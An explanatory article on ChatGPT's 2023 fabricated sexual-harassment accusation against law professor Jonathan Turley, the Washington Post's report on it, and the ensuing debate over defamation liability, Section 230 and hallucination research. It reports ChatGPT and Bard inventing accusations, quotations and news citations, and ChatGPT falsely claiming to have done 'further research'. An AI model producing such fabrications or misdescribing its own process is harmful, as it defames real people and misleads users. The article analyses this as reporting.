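# The Washington Post's report on ChatGPT's false accusation against Jonathan Turley

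## What ChatGPT said about Turley and what the Post found

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT falsely accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, of sexual harassment. It cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Post reporters Pranshu Verma and Will Oremus covered the incident on 5 April 2023 in *ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal and named a real law prof*. Lawyers have since argued about who should be held responsible for such falsehoods.

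Every part of the accusation was false. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a vast body of text. When a language model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. The reference to the Post was a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to an article, quotation or document that does not exist.

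### Volokh's prompt and the answer

ChatGPT gave the answer about Turley in a test by Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free speech law who then taught at the University of California, Los Angeles. Volokh was writing with colleagues about whether people could sue the makers of language models for libel, and he wanted examples. He published his first on 17 March 2023 in *Large Libel Models*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog he shares with other law professors. He had asked ChatGPT what a certain man, whom he identified only by initials, "was accused of". The answer included a guilty plea to a federal fraud charge, but Volokh could find no record of any such plea or prosecution. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT changed the date of the plea from 2019 to 2018 and added a second charge. In response to further questions, it gave quotations attributed to Reuters, The Guardian and the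 Post, none of which he could find.

Volokh first thought he had used GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, but then corrected himself and said it was the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had the same fault. When he asked it for at least six real crimes by real law professors, with newspaper quotations, at least four of the six items it returned seemed to be invented.

Late that month he put a similar question to ChatGPT, asking whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. He added, "please include at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles." ChatGPT named five professors. Three of the five stories appeared to be false, including the one about Turley, as he later said in Fox News' *AI falsely accuses professor of sexual harassment, highlighting disinformation dangers*.

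In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley reproduced the entry about himself, which was fourth on the list under the heading "Georgetown University Law Center (2018)". In it, ChatGPT falsely claimed that a former student had accused him of inappropriate comments on a class trip. It also made up a quotation about a complaint alleging "sexually suggestive comments" and an attempt to touch her during a law school trip to Alaska. ChatGPT cited the source as "Washington Post, March 21, 2018".

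None of this was true. Turley has never taught at Georgetown, which is a different university in the same city. In 35 years of teaching, he had never taken students on a trip, to Alaska or anywhere else. Nobody had ever accused him of sexual harassment or assault. The article did not exist either. The Post's reporters looked for it and found only one story from March 2018 that quoted Turley. In that story, dated 25 March, he talked about his former student Michael Avenatti, who was then representing the adult-film actress Stormy Daniels in her lawsuits against President Donald Trump.

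Anyone could have checked two of these points in a few minutes against the George Washington faculty list and the Post's archive, but an ordinary user might not have bothered. In his March post, Volokh had worried that people would trust such answers because of the quotation marks.

Some retellings of the false accusation differ from ChatGPT's answer, which described a complaint about an attempt to touch one former student. Turley's own summary refers to "groping law students", and Sankaran (2023), in *ChatGPT cooks up fake sexual harassment scandal and names real law professor*, an article for The Independent, wrote of "assaulting students".

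Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, complained in *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023) that Volokh's queries seemed designed to trigger a hallucination. He argued that a program meant to give users what they ask for will supply five examples if the user demands five, even if it has to make one up. He also wondered how many searches Volokh had run before he got a false answer.

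This objection has some merit, because a handful of prompts chosen by the person who wrote them cannot show how often ChatGPT defames people. But Volokh had already pointed out that he asked about misconduct, never for anything false, and that other users might well ask similar questions out of general interest or because they had heard a rumour. His earlier test is also hard to reconcile with Patrice's explanation, since the question that first produced the non-existent guilty plea did not ask for a set number of examples or for quotations.

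### The column, the report and the second chatbot

Volokh emailed Turley about what he had found. Turley at first thought it comical, then menacing. He is a conservative legal commentator who contributes to Fox News and writes a column for USA Today. He was used to false stories about himself, and he writes that his work has brought death threats and campaigns to have him fired. He described the episode in his USA Today column on Monday 3 April, and complained that a company that learns of such a falsehood can "blame it on the bot" and offer only small adjustments.

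The Post's report followed two days later. Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Washington Post on ChatGPT Making Up Defamatory Accusations*, wrote that Turley's column had prompted it. Patrice doubted that the newspaper would have been interested if the fabricated citation had named another publication. That may be so, but Verma and Oremus also covered Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who was threatening to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, and they asked outside experts what was going wrong. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told them that because these systems respond so confidently, users find it very difficult to tell facts from falsehoods. CJR's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023) repeated her remark a week later.

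The reporters also ran Volokh's exact prompt again. The free version of ChatGPT declined to answer it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could search the web, repeated the false claim that Turley had been accused of harassing a student on a class trip in 2018. It cited Turley's USA Today column, which he had written to say the story was untrue. Oremus added in a social media thread about the report that Bing had also cited several other sites' write-ups of the column.

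The first result, a refusal, may be a sign that OpenAI had dealt with the problem, as Oremus thought, but one refusal is weak evidence because ChatGPT often gives different answers to the same question. Volokh had noticed this in March, when he tried to reproduce other people's examples and could not.

Bing's error was different and more troubling. Instead of inventing a source, Bing cited a real column in which Turley denied the accusation, but it repeated the accusation and left out his denial. Oremus compared the result to an ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail, because a second system was now presenting the first one's false claim as documented fact.

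Niko Felix, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Post that when people sign up, the company tries to be as transparent as possible that ChatGPT "may not always generate accurate answers". He called improving factual accuracy "a significant focus" and said the company was making progress. Katy Asher, Microsoft's communications director, told the Post that the company was taking steps to keep search results safe and accurate. She listed content filtering, operational monitoring and abuse detection, and said users are explicitly told that they are dealing with an AI system. Turley quoted Microsoft's reply on his blog and complained that people in his position had no clear way to seek redress.

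Neither company disputed that the accusation was false. Both relied on disclaimers that warn users what the product is or how far to trust it. Volokh, commenting on the two statements the same day, thought disclaimers were good in themselves but unlikely to be much of a defence in court.

The following year, Turley wrote in a column he republished as *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) that he had decided not to sue and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

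### What he would have had to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to a third party, that harms someone's reputation. Written defamation is called libel. The person suing must also show that the defendant was at fault. *Can AI Defame?* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the required fault as "actual malice" or some lesser carelessness about the truth.

Turley could easily have proved that the statement was false, and probably that it was published. In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* lists personal letters and telephone calls as examples. On that reading, the statement was published when the answer appeared on Volokh's screen, but it would not have been if Turley had typed the prompt himself and nobody else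 had seen the answer. Some people argued in 2023 that a chatbot's private reply to one user could not count as publication.

Fault is a harder question. American law has two main standards, and which one applies depends largely on who is suing. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with spite. The rule goes back to *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision, and it protects a great deal of honest error, but not a publisher who deliberately avoids learning the truth. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh describes a later case in which a newspaper had access to tapes that supported the plaintiff's side, but nobody there listened to them. The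 Court held that a jury could find actual malice in that.

Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Turley would very likely have counted as a public figure because of his columns and television appearances, and so would have faced the higher standard.

Both fault standards were made for people, such as a reporter who knows a statement is false, suspects it is, or fails to check it. No one at OpenAI had written the sentence about Turley or read it before Volokh did, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court should consider. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor at the University of Utah, said in CJR's *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (2024) that the fault rules presuppose "a real human speaker with a real human state of mind". She still expected the courts to find some way to impose liability.

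The Post's report simplified the law by saying that a libel claim has to show real-world damage, which is true of only some claims. In most states, a person can sue for libel without proving any particular loss, as Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, and some stricter states still presume harm when the accusation is grave enough, such as one of a serious crime. The Supreme Court has limited these rules by requiring a private individual who sues over a matter of public concern, and who can prove only negligence, to show some damage to reputation and a resulting financial loss or emotional distress. A plaintiff who proves actual malice doesn't have to show such harm. So Turley, as a public figure, would have had more to prove about OpenAI's state of mind and less about his own losses.

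Even where the law presumes harm, the amount of harm affects whether a suit is worth bringing. ChatGPT's answer reached one reader, who disbelieved it and checked. Most people who know of the false story learned of it from Turley's column or later coverage. Volokh concedes that one response to one user will usually do limited damage. But he thinks a lawsuit might uncover more damage, since other people may have asked similar questions and the company's logs would contain the answers they received. A chatbot built into a search engine, as Bing's was, has far more potential readers.

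### The dispute over Section 230

Turley might first have had to overcome Section 230, the 1996 US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Under the official text on govinfo, a court may not treat such a service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". A person libelled on a web page therefore cannot sue Google for linking to it in search results, and has to pursue whoever wrote the page.

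In Turley's case it is difficult to say who that would be, since neither the Post nor anyone else had written the article. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* cites the statute's definition of a content provider, which includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information. Volokh argues that this describes a company whose program assembles a new accusation word by word. Bing's answer did rest on something a person had written, Turley's own column. But the column contains the accusation only to deny it, and an answer that leaves out the denial is arguably new content too.

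In April 2023 it was unclear whether the legal shield would cover a program like ChatGPT. Justice Neil Gorsuch had raised the question at a Supreme Court hearing that February. The legal affairs site Lawfare brought together two specialists who disagreed. Matt Perault of the University of North Carolina thought the shield would not apply, while Jess Miers of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress thought companies should have the protection.

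The Post's report also left the matter unsettled, along with whether a plaintiff could show enough damage to a reputation. According to Foley & Lardner's *Shabbi Khan Comments on Potential of Chatbots to Spread Misinformation*, Khan, a partner at the firm, told the reporters that companies might escape suits over false statements that do too little damage to be worth litigating. He also said that if Section 230 does not apply, a company that trains its model to prefer some statements over others to make it safer could see a plaintiff use that training to argue that the company bears more responsibility for the model's output.

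## Why a chatbot invents an accusation and a source for it

OpenAI's share of the blame for the false answer about Turley depends partly on how ChatGPT produced it. The version Volokh used in 2023 could not search the web or a newspaper archive. It had only a language model, which takes the text so far and gives each possible next word a probability. The program picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

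A request like Volokh's is usually followed by a list in which each item has a professor, a school, an allegation, a quotation and a newspaper. A well-known law professor's name is a likely way to begin an item, because such names appear in many articles. The model then predicts a school to go with the name, an allegation to suit the topic, a quotation to suit the allegation, and a newspaper and date. Georgetown and the Post are plausible choices for a professor who works in Washington.

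This is a reconstruction, since Volokh could not see inside the model, but it would explain why the false entry looked so much like a real one. Each part fits the parts before it, and the program never compares the result with anything outside the text. Volokh wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that he would have thought OpenAI's programmers would make the software check that anything in quotation marks was a real quotation.

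Patrice's point about the demand for five examples fits this account, because a shorter list is an unlikely continuation of such a request.

### Facts without a pattern

Chatbots rarely misspell words but often get dates and titles wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to whether there is a pattern to learn. Spelling follows patterns, but a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The researchers asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A quotation or an article's publication date is similarly hard to infer from other examples.

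Their mathematical argument compares writing with judging. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of plausible errors, which the model has to sort. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text. Both corrections are usually small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates for every right one, and the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large amount of text, tends to push δ towards zero. If the model can tell right birthdays from wrong ones no better than chance, it gets half of them wrong. Doubling that error rate gives one, so nearly every birthday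 the model writes will be false.

By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make more errors about rarer facts. The researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers, and used citation counts as a stand-in for how often each paper appears in training text. The models' error rate, which counts both invented and missing authors, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. These models are old by late-2026 standards, but the pattern held for all three and in all eight academic fields. A multiple-choice version of the test suggested that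 the models had often stored the right names but failed to retrieve them, so missing knowledge is not the whole explanation.

Turley is well known, but his fame helps a model only with facts about him that are widely reported. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, found that large commercial models failed to recognise the subject of a question about 12% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller models. Even so, roughly 40% of the larger models' answers contained one false detail.

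### Why the model does not say "I don't know"

A finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid it by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and responding "I don't know" to everything else. Companies put their models through a second stage of training, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods confidently. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to how developers score models.

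Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing therefore earns an expected tenth of a point, while abstaining earns nothing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake. At a level of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

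The incentive is real, but three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and their explanation puts much of the responsibility on the field's shared tests. A company still decides what to reward when it trains its own model, and whether it values a high test score more than a model that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

### The R.R. transcript

Volokh's exchange about a man he called R.R. shows how a chatbot can make one false statement and then invent evidence to support it. Volokh first asked ChatGPT what R.R. was accused of. He and a co-author had in fact publicly accused R.R. of arranging a scheme to obtain court orders by fraud. ChatGPT described that accusation, then added the invented guilty plea. News stories about fraud often end in a plea, so this was a likely continuation of the text.

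When Volokh asked for more details, ChatGPT supplied a $50,000 fine and an agreement to cooperate with investigators. When he asked for the case number, it replied that it had no access to up-to-date legal records. But when he asked for its source, it presented the changed date and the second charge as the result of "further research". The program could not search for anything, and "further research" is a phrase that often comes before a correction.

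ChatGPT now cited Reuters, the Post and a press release from the US Justice Department. Asked for the release's web address, it wrote that it could not find the release but still had the news reports. It then produced the made-up quotations, all dated 5 or 6 December 2018. At Volokh's request, it expanded the Reuters quotation into a paragraph that included a sentencing date. It eventually described an Arizona indictment that named a second defendant, who also seems never to have faced charges there.

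The model predicted each answer from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Once ChatGPT had claimed there was a plea, it was more likely to produce quotations confirming the claim than to retract it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in newer models, which hallucinate more in the later turns of a conversation as early errors carry forward. ChatGPT's refusal to give a case number suggests that it could decline some requests for details it did not have, but it supplied newspaper quotations when Volokh asked for them.

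Volokh confused the two models because he had followed a link on OpenAI's GPT-4 page. In his follow-up post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Correction re*, he reported that GPT-4 did not repeat these answers but made similarly false accusations about R.R. in response to other questions.

### Did the questions cause the falsehoods?

Some of Volokh's readers shared Patrice's suspicion of his prompts and argued that he had "primed" the model by asking for bad news. *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, provides evidence that the wording of a question matters. It found that questions with a false assumption built into them caused hallucinations in every model it covered, while plain factual questions caused the fewest. The day after the R.R. post, Volokh reported that he got similar results by typing only the man's name. He deleted that claim after a colleague tried the same thing, got no guilty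 plea, and suggested that his earlier searches might have influenced his result.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Model*, he repeated his defence of the prompts and added new evidence from a session with Bard, then Google's chatbot, in which he first entered only his own name. Bard gave a largely accurate biography but ended it by calling him controversial and saying that some people found his views too extreme. When he asked who had said so, Bard named several organisations, including the Anti-Defamation League, which it said had condemned his position on flag burning. He then asked for the League's exact words, and Bard made up quotations.

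Volokh next asked Bard what else had made him controversial. Bard answered, falsely, that people had criticised him for hiring a student accused of sexual harassment. When he asked who had criticised him and when, Bard gave the full title of a 2018 New York Times article that does not exist. To his knowledge, Volokh has never hired such a student.

The harmful inventions came only after he had asked about criticism, so the session does not quite show that a neutral question leads to libel. But Bard had raised the subject itself, and a curious employer or reporter could easily have asked the same follow-up questions. Priming partly explains these falsehoods, but it does not make the user responsible for them. Volokh's question about law schools also did not rest on a false assumption, since law professors have faced real accusations.

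Newer models are better at rejecting false assumptions, though far from perfect. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own test results, Claude Mythos Preview rejected them 80% of the time in 2026, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### When the chatbot can search

An obvious remedy is to let the chatbot look things up. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how companies respond to AI incidents, includes the case of a Norwegian man who ChatGPT falsely said had killed two of his sons. ChatGPT now includes current news when it searches for information.

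A chatbot with search sends a query, copies passages from the pages it finds into its working text, and predicts an answer from that text. Real sources make it less likely to invent an entire article, but because the answer is still a prediction, it can misstate what they say. It can merge two people with similar names, or repeat an accusation and omit the source's denial, as Bing did when it used Turley's column.

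Fan and colleagues measured how often models with web search hallucinate on hard questions about law, medicine, research and coding. The best combination they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time; without search, the same model did so about 60% of the time. A common error was citing a real source for a claim it did not support. In one example, a model correctly cited a paper about a set of test questions but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error. The questions were deliberately difficult and stronger models have since appeared, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for everyday use.

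### Error rates in 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about real people. The smaller o4-mini hallucinated on 48%, and the older o1 on 16%. Recent figures of this kind are scarce, and most current tests cover general knowledge instead.

One of these is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which covers subjects such as law, health and business. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, at 68%.

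Progress has not been steady. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience by 14 points to 50%. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 also abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis changed its questions in October, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable. Still, a range from 4% to 50% suggests that the amount of guessing depends a good deal on developers' choices.

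OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. The second measure is close to what someone in Turley's position would care about, although it covers only errors that users reported.

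*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a test even closer to Turley's case, in which the developers of this open model tried to make it invent details of a non-existent lawsuit against a private person. The model almost always rejected the premise, except in a language with little training text. On a much smaller scale, the researcher Martin Monperrus has asked many models about himself. GPT-5.1 made two false statements, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 made none. Results about one person are weak evidence, but they fit the general improvement.

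### The block on Turley's name

In late 2024, ChatGPT turned out to have a much cruder safeguard. Users noticed that it broke down whenever the name David Mayer came up, and 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that "Jonathan Turley" had the same effect. Typing his name, even halfway through a conversation, produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Simon Willison, in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the problem affected only the consumer apps, not the interface that other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. That suggests OpenAI added a filter on top of the model rather than changing the model itself.

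An OpenAI spokesman declined to discuss individual cases but said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy", according to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database. The company later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name, and fixed it. Turley's name still triggered the error after that, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, and OpenAI did not explain why.

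ChatGPT most likely blocked certain names because of complaints about false answers. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that the name of Australian mayor Brian Hood was already breaking ChatGPT in 2023, about a month after he threatened to sue. But the blocked names also included Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, and 404 Media could find no obvious reason for that.

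Turley compared himself to Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain whom other characters are afraid to name, and complained that OpenAI had dealt with the problem "not by erasing the error but erasing the individuals". He thought that companies with no legal liability had little reason to do better, though he did not suspect a conspiracy or retaliation. He also asked whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. He had a point, since the filter also blocked every true statement about him and about anyone else called Jonathan Turley. It was much broader than Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal, which targets specific false statements.

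It is unclear whether the block still applies. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, was still reporting Turley's complaint in April 2025 but described no new test of his name. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change.

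## The arguments for and against holding the company liable

Turley complained that he had nobody to hold to account. He had sometimes asked news organisations for corrections, but this time there was "no journalist or editor to call", according to *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), the Washington Post report under another headline. On his blog, Turley added that people often learn of such a story too late to trace where it began. He quoted Ray Donovan, Ronald Reagan's labour secretary, who once asked, "Where do I go to get my reputation back?"

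A newspaper that prints a false accusation has an author, an editor and an article it can correct, but ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user, so there is no single text to correct. The person accused may never learn who else has read the falsehood. Turley knew which company ran ChatGPT, but it was unclear whether he had a legal claim against it. By December 2024, he thought any solution would probably have to come from legislation.

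Volokh thinks existing law already gives some people a claim. He set out his argument on The Volokh Conspiracy and in a 2023 article for the Journal of Free Speech Law, *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output*. In one post, he imagines a company that runs a background-check website. A user types in the name Jack Schmack, and the site falsely reports a conviction for child molestation, with made-up quotations from court records. The company warns that the site may be wrong but also boasts that it does a better job than most people would. Schmack tells the company about the error, and it does nothing. Volokh thinks Schmack could sue, and that a chatbot's maker is in much the same position as the company. His opponents dispute nearly every step of that comparison.

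### Whose words are they?

Jess Miers argues in detail for protecting chatbots under Section 230 in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). Courts ask whether the defendant runs an interactive computer service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether someone else created the content. For ChatGPT, only the last is in serious doubt.

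Miers relies on a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates. The court held that a site loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. It refused to protect the site's drop-down menus, which allegedly led users to give discriminatory answers, but protected a blank box for additional comments because users could write whatever they liked there. Miers thinks ChatGPT is like the blank box because it produces nothing until a user asks, does not encourage unlawful requests, and draws on text that other people put on the web. She adds that courts have protected the snippets Google shows under search results and the search terms that search engines suggest.

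Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, replies that a snippet quotes an existing page, while a chatbot composes its own text. Section 230 protects a blogger who pastes in a defamatory post that someone else wrote for the internet, but not one who copies each word from a different page and arranges the words into a new accusation. On *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, Volokh allowed that a company might be immune if the false claim was already in the training text (Frazier and Volokh, 2025). But a model can also turn accurate sources into a false statement, which he calls "gold in, garbage out".

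Volokh's argument is stronger, at least on the facts of Turley's case. Nobody has found a source for the false accusation, and Volokh's question did not mention Turley, so it is hard to argue that either the web or the user supplied it. In the comments under her article, Miers conceded that her argument about remixed web text was not her strongest and relied more on the user's prompt. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the statute, have also suggested that it does not cover generative AI.

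### Would a reader believe it?

A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. OpenAI relied on that rule when Mark Walters, a radio host, sued it over a false answer suggesting that he had embezzled money. *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* (Calvert, 2025) describes the company's argument that no reasonable person would have read the answer as fact, because ChatGPT's terms of use warn that answers may not accurately reflect real people and the site carries other warnings. AEI reported that a judge later ruled for OpenAI, partly because of those warnings.

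Calvert compares this defence to the case of Jerry Falwell, a preacher who lost a libel claim over an obscene magazine parody because the jury decided that no reasonable reader would believe it. Some of Volokh's fellow scholars go further and compare a chatbot's output to a message from a Ouija board or Scrabble tiles drawn from a bag.

Volokh answers that the legal test is how an average reader would understand a statement, and most readers are not experts on language models. OpenAI advertised GPT-4's high score on the bar exam, so it can hardly argue in court that the program's answers are nonsense. It has also acknowledged that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models improve, because users learn to trust the models. Wang and Musser, whose law school clinic at New York University filed a brief in the Walters case, make a similar objection in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're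 a Criminal. Can You Sue?* They point out that companies now place AI answers at the top of search results.

Volokh also doesn't think a general disclaimer excuses a specific false statement. Users who accept the terms of use may give up some of their own rights, but not Turley's. He wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that a newspaper could not escape libel suits by printing a front-page warning that it sometimes publishes inaccurate information. People who pass on an accusation are usually liable even if they call it a rumour or say they don't believe it. There are narrow exceptions, such as telling a friend about a rumour that the friend's employee is a thief. Labelling the text as fiction might protect a company, but one that wants people to rely on its chatbot has little reason to do that.

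The comparison with rumours is persuasive because a doubtful accusation can still do harm. An employer with plenty of applicants may reject someone over an accusation that is only 60% likely to be true. The false answer about Turley also looked like a factual report because it included a quotation and cited a newspaper. Volokh's disbelief is more relevant to how much harm the answer did than to whether it stated a fact.

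### Whose knowledge counts?

OpenAI's other main argument in the Walters case was that it was not at fault, because there was no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI was even aware of the output" before the user saw it, let alone knew that it was probably false. Nina Brown, a professor quoted by Calvert, adds that chatbots have no mental states and so cannot be careless or reckless.

Volokh accepts much of this. A company is very unlikely to know, when it designs a program, that the program will libel a particular person. But he thinks courts should look at what the people running the company know, and a complaint can change that. His notice-and-blocking proposal, as he describes it on The Volokh Conspiracy, would work roughly like this:

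1. The person tells the company about the false statement and provides evidence. R.R., for example, could point out that the quotations do not appear in the newspapers ChatGPT cited and that there is no record of a federal prosecution.
2. Someone at the company checks. A Google search and a search of a news database should show whether a quotation is real.
3. The company adds the false claim to a list of things its program must not output.
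4. Whenever the model writes an answer, separate software compares the answer with the list and removes any match. The company does not have to retrain the model.
5. If the company fails to do this fairly promptly and the program repeats the claim, the company is now communicating something it knows to be false. That is actual malice, so even a public figure could sue.

Volokh compares the company to a newspaper whose reporter calls R.R. and hears that he never pleaded guilty to anything. The reporter has to look into that, and printing the story without doing so would be reckless, even though checking every such denial takes staff a great deal of time.

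One difference is that a newspaper's employees write its stories, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote the answer about Turley. Volokh therefore compares the company to a bookseller, who doesn't write the books but can be liable for continuing to sell one after learning that it contains a specific libel. Property owners can face similar liability for defamatory material that other people post on their premises. Volokh thinks an AI company should be at least as responsible as a bookseller, because it made the program and can change it.

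He concedes that the filter would miss some rewordings of the false claim and block some harmless mentions of the person. Users could find ways around it, though he expects that few would try and those who did would know not to trust the result. He would not make the company investigate real disputes, such as when a chatbot accurately reports a credible source's accusation and the accused person denies it. The company would only have to take reasonable steps, but if it argued that filtering was impractical, he would make it prove this rather than let a court assume it.

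On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Frazier and Volokh discussed Jeffery Battle's lawsuit against Microsoft. Battle, an aerospace expert, sued because the company's software confused him with a man with a similar name who had gone to prison for levying war against the United States. Volokh thought it would be simple to write code that looks for Battle's name near that accusation. He saw ChatGPT's refusal to discuss certain people as a crude first version of such a control.

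A larger weakness of notice-and-blocking is that it does nothing about the first false answer. It also depends on the victim finding out, and most people never see what a chatbot tells strangers about them. Under Volokh's own theory, Turley would have had a weak claim over the original answer, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it. His claim would have been much stronger if ChatGPT had kept repeating the accusation after the company learned from his column and the Post's enquiries that it was false.

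### Careless design

Volokh has a separate negligence theory for private individuals that does not depend on notice. He borrows it from product liability. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can argue that a reasonable change to the software would have prevented the accident. Someone libelled by a chatbot could make a similar argument.

Volokh first suggests that the program should check that a quotation exists before putting it in quotation marks. If that proves impractical, he proposes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that the program should use quotation marks only in fiction and hypotheticals.

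He also suggests having the program recheck any answer that appears to accuse someone of misconduct. When he asked GPT-4 for ten law professors with criminal convictions, it falsely reported that one real professor had faced allegations of plagiarism. It withdrew the claim and apologised when he asked for more detail, but a user who had not asked would have believed the accusation.

A company's preparations could also matter in court. Volokh found that OpenAI's 100-page document on GPT-4 discussed hate speech, self-harm and attack planning but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation.

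Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew that ChatGPT sometimes hallucinates. Wang and Musser reject this because every company knows that chatbots hallucinate, so by that standard none could release one. They also reject OpenAI's argument that it cannot be at fault because no human can monitor answers in real time. That would leave people with no remedy even if the company knew its program kept repeating the same false claim. They would instead ask whether a better design was available and whether the company properly monitored its product after release.

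Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* says that plaintiffs may bring more claims based on defective design, and that courts may soon require companies to hand over records of how they handled complaints. Such cases would probably depend on competing expert testimony. But now that chatbots routinely search the web, companies will find it harder to argue that their chatbots can't check a quotation.

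### What liability would cost

If companies are liable for whatever their chatbots produce, people could ask for a false story and then sue over it. Techdirt's *OpenAI Sued For Defamation Over ChatGPT 'Hallucination'* (2023) makes this argument about the Walters case, adding that the one person who saw the answer knew it was false and that it did no harm. Miers also warns that plaintiffs could turn ChatGPT into a "perpetual litigation machine". Under the usual rules, plaintiffs could not sue over an answer that only they had seen, because it would not count as published. But a friend could type the question instead, and a court would then have to decide whether the friend had asked for a falsehood or for information.

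The argument about harm applies to Turley almost as well as to Walters. Patrice thought the episode overblown, though he called the hallucinations a serious problem. He pointed out in Above the Law that social media has long spread misleading claims about people, and doubted that ChatGPT was worse than an algorithm that turns someone's parents against a poll worker. But his comparison leaves out that a person defamed on social media can at least sue whoever wrote the post, which matters to Turley's complaint.

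Volokh himself describes the drawbacks of liability in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. Once a few strong claims succeed, weaker ones will follow, and each will be expensive to defend against even if the company wins. Juries may misjudge the technical evidence, and insurers may refuse to cover the risk. OpenAI, which he says was worth almost $30 billion in 2023, could afford these expenses, but a start-up might not. Companies might also become so cautious that their chatbots say little about real people, even when the information is true. The law lets people criticise public officials more freely, and a newspaper reporter usually knows whether the subject of a story is one. A chatbot may not be able to tell, so it might soften its answers about everyone.

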